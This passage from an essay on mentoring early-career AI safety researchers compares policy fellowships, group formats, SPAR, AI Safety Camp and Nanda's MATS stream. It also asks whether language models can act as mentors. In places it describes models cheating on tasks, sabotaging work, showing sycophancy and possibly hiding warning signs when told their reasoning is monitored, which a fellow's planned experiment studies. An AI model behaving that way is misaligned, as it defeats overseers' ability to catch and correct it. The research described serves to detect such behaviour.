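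Now suppose Ines gives the original memo to the legislative director of a senator's office, nine days before a hearing. The director reads half a page and asks what the senator is supposed to do. The answer is on page seven. Then she asks:

- Does the senator sit on the committee that would handle this?
- Which agency would run the tests, and does it have the staff and the legal authority?
- Who will call us to complain, and what will they say?
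- Could anyone in the other party support it?
- What would we accept if we can't get all of it?

The director thinks a testing requirement has no chance this year. But a bill already under negotiation could include a paragraph requiring companies to report which tests they ran and what they found. Ines is disappointed because this drops independent testing. The director replies that a later bill could build on the reports. She also knows a senator in the other party who dislikes new regulators but worries about the software the military buys, so he might support a reporting rule.

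The memo shrinks to one page, with the recommendation at the top, followed by two reasons, the main objection and a reply, and three questions for the hearing. The calculation becomes one sentence: "A model can pass 300 tests and still sabotage thousands of tasks a day."

While shortening the draft, the director also changes "the tests found no sabotage" to "the tests showed that the model was safe". A research mentor would have noticed the error, but Ines has to catch it herself. A fellow in an office like this needs someone technical to ask, and should find out early what she is allowed to show them.

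### Credit and secrecy

Suppose the reporting paragraph becomes law after two think tanks recommended something like it, staff in six offices edited it, and a news story about a hacked hospital changed several votes. Nobody can tell whether it would have passed without Ines's memo, so neither she nor the director learns much about whether the advice was good.

Ines may have left by the time it passes. The early-career fellows described in TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs* served from January through October 2026, and Congress often passes in December its annual defense bill, which includes many technology provisions.

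Policy mentors' intuitions, like research mentors', are most trustworthy where feedback is quick. A legislative director finds out within days whether an office will support an amendment, but may never find out whether a rule made an AI system safer.

Secrecy makes it harder to show good work to others. A research fellow can leave with a published report, but someone who spent a year in a policy office may have written 40 memos that she can't show an employer. Her best contribution may have been persuading her boss not to support a bad bill. She therefore depends heavily on her supervisor's reference.

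Employers may not know how to interpret that reference. In the MATS interviews, recommendations from known AI safety researchers carried much more weight than general academic praise. Similarly, a staff director's praise may mean little to a safety nonprofit in Berkeley, even if it helps a candidate get hired in Washington. In the first month, Ines could ask her supervisor which topics she may mention later. She could also write a separate sample memo using only public information. TechCongress offers its mid-career fellows an optional extra month to write about their experience and look for work.

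### Loyalties and funders

A legislative director works for an elected official, so her job may include rejecting even a very good proposal from Ines if it would upset a large employer in the senator's state. She should tell Ines the real reason, because otherwise Ines may think her own analysis was wrong.

Researchers have institutional ties too. GovAI advises frontier AI companies on their safety frameworks, and some of its alumni later work for such companies. These ties give its supervisors useful knowledge, but a fellow who wants to write a harsh report about one of these companies might reasonably ask whether it would cause trouble. I found nothing in GovAI's published descriptions to suggest that such reports have done so, and a fellow who asks early can still choose another supervisor.

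A reference from one party's office may count against a mentee who applies to the other's. Several programs try to work with both parties. GovAI recruits a bipartisan cohort in Washington. The Horizon Institute for Public Service ran a workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, whose programs include a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. Horizon's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026) says that many past participants went on to fellowships run by the two organizations. A mixed cohort also lets fellows practice disagreeing with people before their jobs require it.

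Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objects to fellows placed in government working on policies in which their funder has an interest. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, he describes the AI industry as putting its own staffers into Congress, where they might write the laws on AI, and calls this "a conflict of interest."

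Horizon replies that the fellowship doesn't pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for ideology. In an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, it said that the fellow and the host decide what to work on, and that it only checks in occasionally to offer career support. It also says it takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs, a site that lists grants and donors.

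If so, Stretton is wrong to describe the fellows as the industry's staffers, at least in Horizon's case. But a foundation can want particular laws even if it sells nothing. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an automatically compiled page that may contain errors, lists $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million from Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also funds GovAI and MATS. If the wiki is right, a newcomer could write her first paper, find a placement and get her next job at organizations that all rely on the same donor. She could notice which opinions are common there without anyone telling her what to think.

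Horizon's strongest defense is that the host is in charge, which works well when the host can judge the fellow's advice. A legislative director can easily reject a proposal that is bad politics. But if she knows little about AI, the subject she took the fellow on for, she can't easily tell whether Ines's 1% is standard statistics or a contested assumption about how models behave.

Turning fellows away would also have drawbacks. In an announcement reposted by Opportunity Desk, Horizon says policymakers complain of a shortage of staff who understand AI and cybersecurity. Horizon benefits from saying so, but GovAI also describes such expertise in government as scarce. An office without its own expert may rely on company lobbyists, who have a more direct interest in the result. Congress could avoid the problem by paying for more technical staff itself. Until it does, an office can ask who funds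 its fellow and have someone with different funders read the fellow's memo before the senator acts on it.

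## How can guidance reach more people than one-to-one mentoring allows?

Most people who apply for a mentor don't get one. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, matches newcomers with mentors for part-time remote projects. It received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs it, expects to accept well over 500 people, or around one applicant in twelve. New mentors take years to train, so programs also look for ways to get more out of each hour of a mentor's time.

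### Sharing a mentor's week

A mentor who meets four mentees separately for an hour a week spends 48 hours over 12 weeks, or 12 hours per mentee. If he instead meets all four together for 90 minutes each week and then each of them alone for 15 minutes, he spends 2.5 hours a week, or 30 hours in total, which is 7.5 hours per mentee. The 18 hours he saves are more than half the time he would need for a second group.

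Each mentee used to get 60 minutes a week on her own project. Now she gets about 37, counting her one-to-one time and a quarter of the group meeting. Ines could use her 15 minutes to ask whether a phrase counts as a warning of cheating, but not to go through 20 of the model's answers. She may also be reluctant to admit in front of three other people that she doesn't understand her own plot.

In return, she hears over 13 hours of feedback on other people's projects in 12 weeks. Feedback on research taste is rare, so this could be very valuable, especially if the projects are similar enough that she can guess what the mentor will say.

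Group meetings save a mentor time only if they replace individual ones. Among the summer 2026 streams that MATS lists, Arthur Conmy's interpretability stream has one scheduled hour-long group meeting a week, though he fairly often arranges extra meetings to check on fellows. A mentor in agent foundations (the theory of what it means for a system to have goals) meets each fellow alone for an hour a week and adds a two-hour group meeting. With four fellows, this would take 18 hours of his time per fellow over 12 weeks, 50% more than individual meetings alone. Some projects in the megastream hold daily meetings without a mentor, which take none of the mentor's time. Peers can find a broken script in these meetings, but they are less likely to notice that the experiment is pointless.

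### Part-time projects and teams

SPAR's mentors choose how many mentees to take and spend two to ten hours a week on them, while mentees typically work five to 20 hours a week. The spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects. Kairos' advertisement *Head of SPAR* lists more than 400 mentees and 130 mentors per round, so a typical mentor has about three mentees. If she divides her time equally among them, each gets between eight and 40 hours of it over 12 weeks.

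SPAR therefore doesn't necessarily take less mentor time per participant than MATS. It reaches more people partly because it looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS scholar, and they can supervise remotely for a few hours a week.

A part-time mentee may get more guidance per hour of work than a full-time one. A MATS fellow who works 40 hours a week and meets her mentor for one of them gets an hour of guidance per 40 hours of work. A SPAR mentee who works ten hours a week and gets a third of her mentor's two weekly hours gets an hour of guidance per 15 hours of work. But she would need 48 weeks to work as many hours as the fellow does in 12.

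Many applicants also choose the same few mentors, which may explain some of the shortage. In autumn 2025, SPAR's most popular project received 249 applications and its least popular received five. SPAR says that well-known mentors and prestigious organizations usually attract the most applicants, and it now marks projects that have fewer.

Kairos has identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after its programs, around 8% of the more than 1,000 people it says it has trained. Kairos considers the count conservative because an AI agent searched for former participants and then staff checked each match. In addition, many participants are students who aren't looking for full-time work yet. But the 80 include people from Kairos's workshops and university groups, so SPAR's own rate is unclear, and nobody knows how many would have found these jobs anyway.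 Kairos plans to hire research managers to support less experienced mentors, and no longer wants to keep SPAR's costs per participant as low as possible.

The AI Safety Camp relies even less on senior researchers. In its first edition in 2018, teams had no teachers, but each team now has a project lead who proposes the project, chooses the members and spends at least ten hours a week on the camp. Someone can lead after one year of a doctorate or after completing a program such as MATS. The organizers comment on proposals and ask former leads to do the same. For the 2026 edition, the camp guaranteed at least one call to everyone who applied on time and assessed their revised proposals rather than their first drafts.

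This puts the experienced people's time where a mistake would do the most harm. If a lead has a bad idea, everyone on the team can lose three months. Once the project starts, though, the members depend mostly on someone who may have finished only one project herself. AI Safety Camp's announcement for 2026 included at least 27 projects, ranging from monitoring AI models to a YouTube channel.

AI Safety Camp is cheap to run. In a fundraising post, it estimated that $300,000 would pay for 40 projects and for stipends for over 150 people, or about $2,000 a person. It lists $1.4 million in later grants to its projects and dozens of jobs taken by alumni, but not the number of participants who got neither. The list includes two founders of Apollo Research, which MATS also presents as one of its successes. Both programs may have helped, but adding their results together would count Apollo twice.

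### Courses, hackathons and advice for everyone

ARENA teaches people to code for alignment research, and its exercises are free online. BlueDot Impact runs online courses in which small groups discuss readings with a facilitator. Neither takes much of a senior researcher's time, since thousands of people can use an exercise written once. Learners find out whether their code works or whether they have misunderstood an argument. This suits the first few weeks, when most of their questions have known answers, but they won't find out from these programs whether their own research questions are worth asking.

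People who already have a project may not want many group discussions. In Winter 2023-24, MATS ran seven weekly discussion groups on AI strategy, led by alumni and others from the field. The median fellow went to four, and 57% would have preferred fewer. A beginner without a mentor or a project might value the same discussions more.

Apart Research runs hackathons, usually over a weekend, and helps some teams continue their projects afterwards. A judge who spends 20 minutes on a four-person team's entry spends five minutes per participant, and mentors can save longer conversations for teams that have already produced something. The other teams get comments only after they have finished. A weekend also favors ideas that work quickly, so a good idea that hasn't worked by the end can look much like a bad one.

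Written and recorded advice takes the least mentor time per person. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 interview, Nanda describes recording himself on his laptop's microphone as he talked through a difficult paper for three hours. He thought the recording had about 5,000 views, which works out to roughly two seconds of his time per view. Several people told him that the paper had made no sense to them until they listened. But readers and viewers still have to apply the advice to their own work, and someone too attached to a flawed idea can agree with a warning about such attachment and still carry on with the idea.

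### Neel Nanda's training phase and research sprint

Nanda combines several of these formats for his MATS stream and begins with many more people than he will supervise. Nanda, in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, describes the steps for the cohort that began training in September 2025:

1. Applicants spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. They can take two more hours to write a summary.
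2. About 32 of them join a paid online phase. For the first three weeks they work part-time, reading papers, going to talks and doing projects of a few days each with other participants.
3. They then work full-time in pairs for two weeks on a research sprint. Nanda chooses about eight people, largely based on how the sprint went.
4. The eight spend 12 weeks in Berkeley, where each pair writes a paper. Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week and gives some help on Slack.

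Meeting four pairs takes Nanda six hours a week, or 72 hours over the research phase. That is nine hours per mentee, compared with 12 if he met each one alone for an hour a week. Yet each mentee spends 18 hours with him, all of it on her own project. A mentee loses much less of his attention by sharing a project than by sharing a meeting with people who work on something else. But she gets less practice at making decisions alone, and employers can't easily tell which partner had the good ideas. Nanda says all of his recent fellows have published the resulting paper at a top machine learning conference as joint first authors.

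The sprint also lets Nanda judge people by research they have just done, which helps applicants with little on their resumes. Five of his eight fellows in summer 2025 had hardly any interpretability experience. But two weeks is a short time to judge anyone, and a partner can make someone look better or worse than they are. Much of the work also falls on applicants, who together spend about 1,200 hours on the first task for every hundred who apply. Nanda tries to make the task useful in itself, and says some people he rejected enjoyed it so much that they decided on a career in research.

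About three quarters of the people who start the online phase don't reach the research phase. In the summer of 2025, five of them found other MATS mentors, and Nanda helped eight to ten turn their sprint projects into papers. Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's, interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda can't take. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) lists a 12-week gap between the online and research phases, which leaves time to find another mentor or give notice at a job.

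According to Nanda, the median participant considers the online phase 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. Participants had to guess at the alternative, and he was quoting them to attract applicants. He also warns that some people find the competition very stressful, and that he is the only mentor for more than 30 participants. Helping so many more people with papers must also add to his 72 hours. The system saves time on each person, but Nanda seems to have used that time to help more people, so his week probably isn't any shorter.

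### What a few hours on a draft can do

Conferences offer even shorter mentoring. *EACL 2026 Student Research Workshop* (Báez Santamaría, Somayajula and Yamaguchi, 2026) describes a scheme at a European conference on language processing in which experienced researchers commented on drafts before students formally submitted them.

The organizers emailed 973 people. Only 39 offered to mentor, 28 of them met the requirements, and 27 gave feedback on a total of 40 papers. Twelve mentors answered a survey. Seven had spent two to four hours mentoring, three had spent less, and two had spent more. Since mentors took about 1.5 papers each, a typical paper probably got one to three hours of mentoring.

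Most of the students who answered a separate survey rated the mentoring good to excellent, and a clear majority thought it had made their contributions clearer. A few gave very low ratings. The problems were mostly practical: mentors didn't know how many rounds of comments to give, students didn't know whether they could ask follow-up questions, and some replies came late. Some drafts were too rough to benefit much, while others were nearly finished. The organizers recommend setting clearer expectations and checking drafts first, which would take little effort.

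Students submitted 32 of the 40 papers. The workshop accepted ten, rejected 21 after review and rejected one without review, which usually means that a paper breaks the rules on format or length. It rejected 3.1% of the mentored papers without review, compared with 14.5% (20 of 138) of the papers from outside the program. Báez Santamaría and colleagues call this difference a strong indicator that the program works.

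The gap in the scheme's favor is weaker evidence for mentoring than it appears. The organizers had already turned away 12 drafts for breaking the rules and warned authors that 13 submissions were missing a required section. These checks could explain the gap even if the mentoring had no effect. With so few papers, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large in the scheme's favor about 6% of the time. The report gives no acceptance rate for the other papers, so it can't show whether mentoring improved the research, and the organizers doubt that the three weeks between the feedback and the deadline were long enough to do so.

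An alignment conference could copy the scheme, but it would help most with the last stage of a project. The formats leave a mentee with quite different kinds of feedback:

| Format | Experienced mentor's time per mentee | Feedback she gets |
|---|---|---|
| An hour alone each week for 12 weeks | 12 hours | Detailed and private, throughout the project |
| Four mentees in a group, with 15 minutes each alone | 7.5 hours | Less on her own work, more on other people's |
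| Nanda's pairs | 9 hours | Detailed, on a shared project |
| SPAR, with three mentees per mentor | 8 to 40 hours | Regular, from a mentor who may be fairly junior |
| AI Safety Camp | Little after the proposal | Frequent, mostly from the lead and teammates |
| Comments on a conference draft | About 1 to 3 hours | On presentation, when the research is mostly done |
| Hackathon | Minutes, unless the team continues | A judgment of the finished entry |
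| Course or written advice | Almost none | Answers to standard questions |

### Working without a supervisor

Many people have no supervisor and must piece together guidance from formats other than one-to-one mentoring. Of MATS's Winter 2023-24 fellows, 24% said that without the program they would have done alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they would have done it with one. Seven of the eight people who would have had a mentor were students, so universities may be the main place to find one outside the programs, though the sample is very small.

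Independent researchers often choose problems badly, and occasional mentoring should help most with that choice. Nanda says research taste takes a long time to gain but very little time to use. Suppose that 40% of Ines's ideas have a flaw that would make 12 weeks of work worthless, and that an experienced researcher would spot half of these flaws in an hour. Talking to that researcher before she starts would save her about 2.4 weeks on average. A twelfth weekly meeting, when she is writing up, is unlikely to save nearly as much.

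A mentee could pay for an hour of a mentor's time if nobody offers it for free. But a mentor who depends on her fees has a reason to be encouraging, and employers will give little weight to a reference she has paid for. It would be better for a program or funder to pay the mentor. Kairos is considering stipends for SPAR's mentors, though it hasn't committed to them.

Feedback also tends to come late, often when a draft is finished and the money is nearly gone. Three independent researchers could form a peer review group and read each other's plans and plots every fortnight. This uses no mentor time, and peers can catch missing baselines and confusing explanations. But they may share the same gaps in knowledge, so the group could agree on a bad experiment.

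Isolation is easier to fix, because shared offices such as the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) and FAR Labs in Berkeley put researchers near people who understand their work. Of the 36 fellows MATS had accepted for its 2024 extension, 56% worked at LISA, 11% at FAR Labs and the rest remotely. The median fellow in the main program considered the office a significant part of the program's value, but research management, seminars and workshops only a small part. That office was full of people in the same program, with mentors and a common schedule, so working among strangers may help less.

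Unstable funding makes the other problems worse. Someone with a six-month grant who applies for the next one three months before the money runs out has only three months of results to show. She will be tempted to choose a safe project and to hide anything that goes wrong with it. A longer grant with a check-in every few months would give her deadlines without the same pressure, particularly if the person she talks to has no say in renewing the grant. Fellows in the Winter 2023-24 cohort were more likely to see funding as an obstacle at the end of the program than at the start, so a good mentor doesn't solve this problem either.

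Much less is known about these supports than about the programs. MATS asked fellows to rate its office, and Báez Santamaría and colleagues surveyed people about comments on drafts. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of independent alignment researchers with and without a peer group, a paid mentor or a grant with check-ins. A funder with a few dozen grantees could start such a comparison by offering half of them, chosen at random, three hours with an experienced researcher.

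No single one of these supports replaces a supervisor, but an office, a peer group, a well-designed grant and a few hours of expert advice could together cover most of what a supervisor does. Ines would still lack someone experienced who remembers what she tried in March, notices when she makes the same mistake in October, and can describe to an employer how she works.

Ines could get closer to this by going back to the same mentor. If he gave her three hours on each project, and she did two projects a year, he would spend 12 hours on her in two years. That is as much time as a summer fellow gets, but he would have seen her choose four problems instead of one.

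## Can language models do part of a mentor's work?

Ines can ask a language model for feedback on her plan at any hour, as many times as she likes, without burdening anyone. The quality of the answers depends on which part of a mentor's work she wants done: explaining background, finding bugs, criticizing a draft, judging an idea, choosing a direction, or vouching for her. Many studies have measured how good the model's answers were or how much people liked them, but only a few have measured whether the person asking learned anything.

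### Explaining background and finding bugs

Models are at their best in engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (models that can run code and use the web on their own) the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and did all of the engineering without help. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

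The papers' original authors were also impressed by the agents' literature reviews. But the agents' finished papers discussed prior work shallowly and cited only 16 and 36 works, compared with 52 and 69 in the originals.

Ines can check a bug fix by running the code. An explanation is harder to check because a wrong one can sound as clear as a right one, so she should check it against the papers it relies on.

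### Comments on drafts

In 2023, Liang and colleagues compared comments on papers from GPT-4 with those from human reviewers. According to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), on average 31% of the points overlapped for papers from Nature journals and 39% for papers from ICLR, a large AI conference. Two human reviewers overlap about as much. Of the 308 researchers who took part, 57% found the model's feedback helpful, and 82% preferred it to at least some human reviews. The study measured agreement and satisfaction, so it can't show whether the papers or their authors improved.

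The largest experiment gave AI feedback to reviewers instead of authors. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly chose about half of the 44,831 reviews at ICLR 2025 to receive it. The system checked for vague criticism, questions the submission already answered, and rude remarks. Generating the feedback took about a minute and cost around 50 cents per review.

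Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% in the control group. Those who revised after feedback added 80 words on average, but many ignored it, so being selected for feedback added only about 14 words to the average review. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative, and the later discussions between authors and reviewers were longer.

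This is good evidence that AI feedback can improve a text, but Thakkar and colleagues didn't test whether the reviewers wrote a better review the next time. The trial may be more relevant to mentors than to mentees. If a mentor writes "needs better baselines" on a draft, a similar system could remind them to name the baselines.

Models are worse at ranking comments by importance. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the same problems as the human experts, including that the agent had picked its examples by hand. The experts considered this one of the worst flaws, but the AI reviews listed it alongside many small ones. The agents responded to serious objections by adding caveats instead of changing the experiment. A beginner could easily do the same, and spend a week on minor comments while leaving a fatal flaw in the paper.

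### Systems built to be mentors

*METIS* (Kumar, Trehan and Chopra, 2026) presents an AI mentor built to take undergraduates from a first idea to a publishable paper. The mentor works out which stage a student has reached, searches the literature and published research advice, checks methods, and remembers earlier conversations. On 90 test questions, other language models rated its answers above those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 71% of comparisons and above those of GPT-5 in 54%. With so few questions, the GPT-5 result is compatible with no difference.

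Language models also played the students who rated how clear and useful the advice was. Fifty human testers then gave METIS between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5 on four questions about qualities such as helpfulness and ease of use, and 90% said they would use it again. This test had no comparison group, and Kumar and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone finished a paper or got better at research. METIS may be a useful assistant, but these results don't show that it can teach.

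Other proposals have even less evidence from students. *A Design Science Blueprint for an Orchestrated AI Assistant in Doctoral Supervision* (2025) proposes an assistant that works alongside a human supervisor and offers only a preliminary evaluation. *AI-Supervisor* (2026) argues that supervision itself can be automated, so that anyone could get expert guidance without joining an elite lab.

### Can models tell good ideas from bad ones?

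An AI mentor that could judge ideas well would be far more valuable than one that could only comment on them. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two ideas from published papers would score better on a set of benchmarks. The ideas might be, for example, two ways of getting around a model's safeguards.

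Ordinary models did no better than guessing, even when they could look up earlier papers. A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on 6,000 older pairs got 77% of 1,585 new pairs right. On 45 harder pairs about language processing, their system got 64% right, while the majority vote of five experts got 49%. The difference is only seven pairs, and each expert spent about nine minutes on a pair, but 49% is still surprisingly low for experts predicting results in their own field.

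Ines would normally use an ordinary model, and she would be asking which idea is worth pursuing, which may not be the one that wins on a benchmark. TASTE comes closer to that question because it uses researchers' strong preferences between safety proposals. Baig and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, and estimate that another experienced researcher would agree on 77%. The model's true rate could be between about 50% and 70%. A commenter on Baig and colleagues' post objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the model did little reasoning and no web searches, so both might do better with more time.

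Models can learn to predict what other researchers will like. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a judge model that was trained on citations and could also judge later papers and papers in new fields. But a paper can be cited because it is fashionable, and a mentee who followed such a model might have joined the fad for sparse autoencoders that Neel Nanda described.

Proposing ideas is a separate skill. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write over 90,000 proposals using literature up to the end of 2025, then compared the proposals with papers published in 2026. The proposals matched few of the human papers, and far more often on the problem than on the method. Eleven reviewers, who weren't told which documents came from a model, gave a sample of the AI proposals 58 out of 100 for presentation and the human papers 63. For expected success, the scores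 were 50 and 71. Proposals that read well but probably won't work are a particular danger to beginners.

These results are limited because none of the six models was a leading company's most capable. Matching what people went on to publish is also a doubtful measure of taste, because the model whose ideas matched the human papers most often, Llama 4 Scout, also got the lowest quality ratings.

### Two tests of choosing a direction

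Two studies from the summer of 2026 seem to conflict on whether AI can direct its own research. Both used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference in the underlying model can't explain the conflict.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions, one about the personas of language models and the other about detecting when data has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and extra computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

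In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five AI agents look for training methods that reduce a known fault, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For comparison, they collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety.

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
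|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer an open question | Raise scores on three to five safety benchmarks |
| Feedback along the way | AI reviews of drafts | A score after every attempt |
| Time | Six days | Up to 48 hours, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt |
| Human comparison | Authors who had spent months on the question | One idea at a time, with up to eight hours for each and no chance to revise it |
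| Result | Rejected, with grades of 2 and 1 out of 6 | Best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults compared |

The agents in the first study began with hypotheses much like the authors' own, then gave up on them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with over half of their $3,000 unspent. One reviewer called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed attempts that no useful signal existed. There were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when tested on one question.

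In the second study, the agents didn't need to judge whether a result was good enough, because the benchmark scored it. They could try about 150 methods and keep the best, and on average they passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Picking the highest of 150 scores also overstates how good the chosen method is. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical measurement error of two points, the highest-scoring one would appear about five points better than it really was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and don't regard the result as a direct comparison because the humans couldn't revise their ideas.

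They also started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that current agents may not need experienced researchers' guidance. But before the agents started, people had chosen the faults, checked the benchmarks and set the rules. Those people had therefore already decided what to measure, which is often the hardest part of choosing a direction in alignment.

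Many alignment questions have no such score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research on hard-to-supervise tasks could contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. To reduce a monitor's false alarms, Ines can give an agent her test set and let it try a hundred variations, but she shouldn't let it decide whether monitoring written reasoning is worth a year of her time.

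### Vouching for someone

A language model can write a favorable reference, but the reference should carry no weight because the model has no reputation to lose if the praise is false.

Language models also make other evidence about a candidate harder to interpret. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes an exercise that about 394 applicants took for the summer 2026 cohort. One of the possible labels was "Cheated", for misuse of AI tools. Honest candidates may come under suspicion too. In the blind review by Zhong and colleagues, reviewers guessed that an AI was the author in 86% of the reviews of AI proposals, but also in 39% of the reviews of human papers. A mentor who saw Ines choose the question and find her own mistake can confirm that she did the work herself.

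### Does AI help stop people from learning?

A mentor sometimes lets mentees struggle because they will learn more that way, while a chatbot usually gives them the answer. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

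The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the gap was largest on questions about debugging. The AI group also wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent a lot of time writing questions to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant:

| How people used the AI | Quiz score | Time |
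|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then made sure they understood it | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all of the code | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started alone, then relied on it more and more | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix their bugs repeatedly | 24% | 31 minutes |

People chose these approaches themselves, and only about four used each one, so the differences could reflect who they were. The overall gap between the two groups is much better evidence, though it may overstate the harm in ordinary work because everyone was told to finish as quickly as possible. But The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* notes that agents, which need even less human involvement than this chat assistant, could make the problem worse.

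Students show a similar pattern. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) cites an experiment reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025). High school students who had practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did worse after losing access to it than students who had never had it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

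In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last round. They may have been struggling already, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned groups. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes from controlled experiments that AI often improves people's work while they use it but leaves their unaided ability unchanged or lower, with the effect depending heavily on how the help is designed.

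None of these experiments tested research judgment. *A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills* (de Freitas, Alves and colleagues, 2026) leaves the effect of heavy AI use on research skills for future work. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) advises early-career researchers to do the parts of their work that build skill without AI until they can do and assess them independently, which seems sensible for now. Ines can let AI format her bibliography, but she should probably find her own bugs for the first few months.

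### Flattery, sameness and secrets

Language models tend to rate research ideas too favorably. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,099 machine learning proposals that conference reviewers had already judged, and Zhong and colleagues cite it as evidence that models rate unsound ideas as sound. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents that got one lenient AI review and several harsh ones gave too much weight to the lenient one.

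Asking for harsh criticism creates the opposite problem. In the same study, the agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft. Since both final papers were bad, nobody can tell whether the reviewer recognized bad work or would have rejected any paper. A mentee should therefore ignore the verdict and focus on the objections, which she can check.

Models also give many people the same advice. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the ideas in a group of proposals differed. In automated research, one of their four areas, human papers scored 88%. Proposals by Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 13% when it chose its own topics, and 63% when it was assigned a topic and could see earlier proposals. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods that agents proposed against sycophancy used the same basic approach. A mentee who asks "What should I work on?" will probably get an answer that many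 others have had, so she would do better to bring a specific question of her own.

Finally, a mentee may not be free to share what she knows with a language model. An unpublished result may belong partly to a collaborator, and a lab's internal notes should never go into an outside service without permission. She can ask her mentor which tools she may use on the project, and she can often get useful criticism by describing an experiment's design without its data or results.

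### A routine for using both

Nobody has tested the routine below, but it borrows from ways of using AI that were associated with better quiz scores. Suppose Ines wants to know whether a model would still show her warning signs if it knew that someone was reading its reasoning. She plans to run 100 tasks twice, the second time with a sentence telling the model that its reasoning is monitored. So far, the model has cheated on 20% of tasks and shown a warning sign in 60% of those cases.

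**1. She commits to a prediction.** Before opening the chat, she writes down that she expects warnings to fall from 60% of cheats to 40%, and that she is 65% sure they will fall at all. She also notes that she thinks the plan's weakest point is the wording of the added sentence.

**2. Ask for objections.** She starts a new conversation and leaves out both her prediction and the fact that the plan is hers, so the model has less to agree with:

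> Here is a plan for an experiment. Give the three objections most likely to change its conclusion, most serious first. For each one, describe a result or calculation that would show whether it is right. Mark any objection that depends on judgment rather than facts. Do not praise the plan, rewrite it or suggest another topic.

**3. Sort the answers.** The first objection is that there will be too few cheats. Ines expects 20 without the added sentence, and perhaps only ten with it if the model becomes more careful. She calculates for herself that she needs about 100 cheats in each condition to detect a fall from 60% to 40% reliably, which means 500 tasks without the sentence and 1,000 with it.

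The second is that the model may stop cheating on some kinds of task but not others, so Ines would be comparing cheats on different kinds of task. To deal with this, she can run each task several times and compare only those on which the model cheats in both conditions. The third is that telling a model about a monitor may affect it differently from letting it work out that there is one. The model advising Ines marks this as a matter of judgment, and she can't settle it.

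**4. She takes the open question to a person.** She sends her mentor three lines covering what she plans, what she has fixed, and whether the experiment is worth 1,500 runs if the real worry is a model that discovers the monitor on its own. She adds her own answer, which is yes, and privately guesses his. He tells her to run 30 tasks first and read every line in which the model mentions the monitor. If it never does, the sentence may have no effect, and the other 1,470 runs would be wasted.

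5. When the results are in, she compares them with her prediction and notes which objections, including her mentor's, mattered. After five or six projects she will have some idea of when to trust each source.

Because the model's first objection covered sample sizes, her mentor didn't have to spend the meeting on them. If he can give her only three hours per project, he can spend more of that time on questions like the third.

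## How much do mentors decide what the next generation works on?

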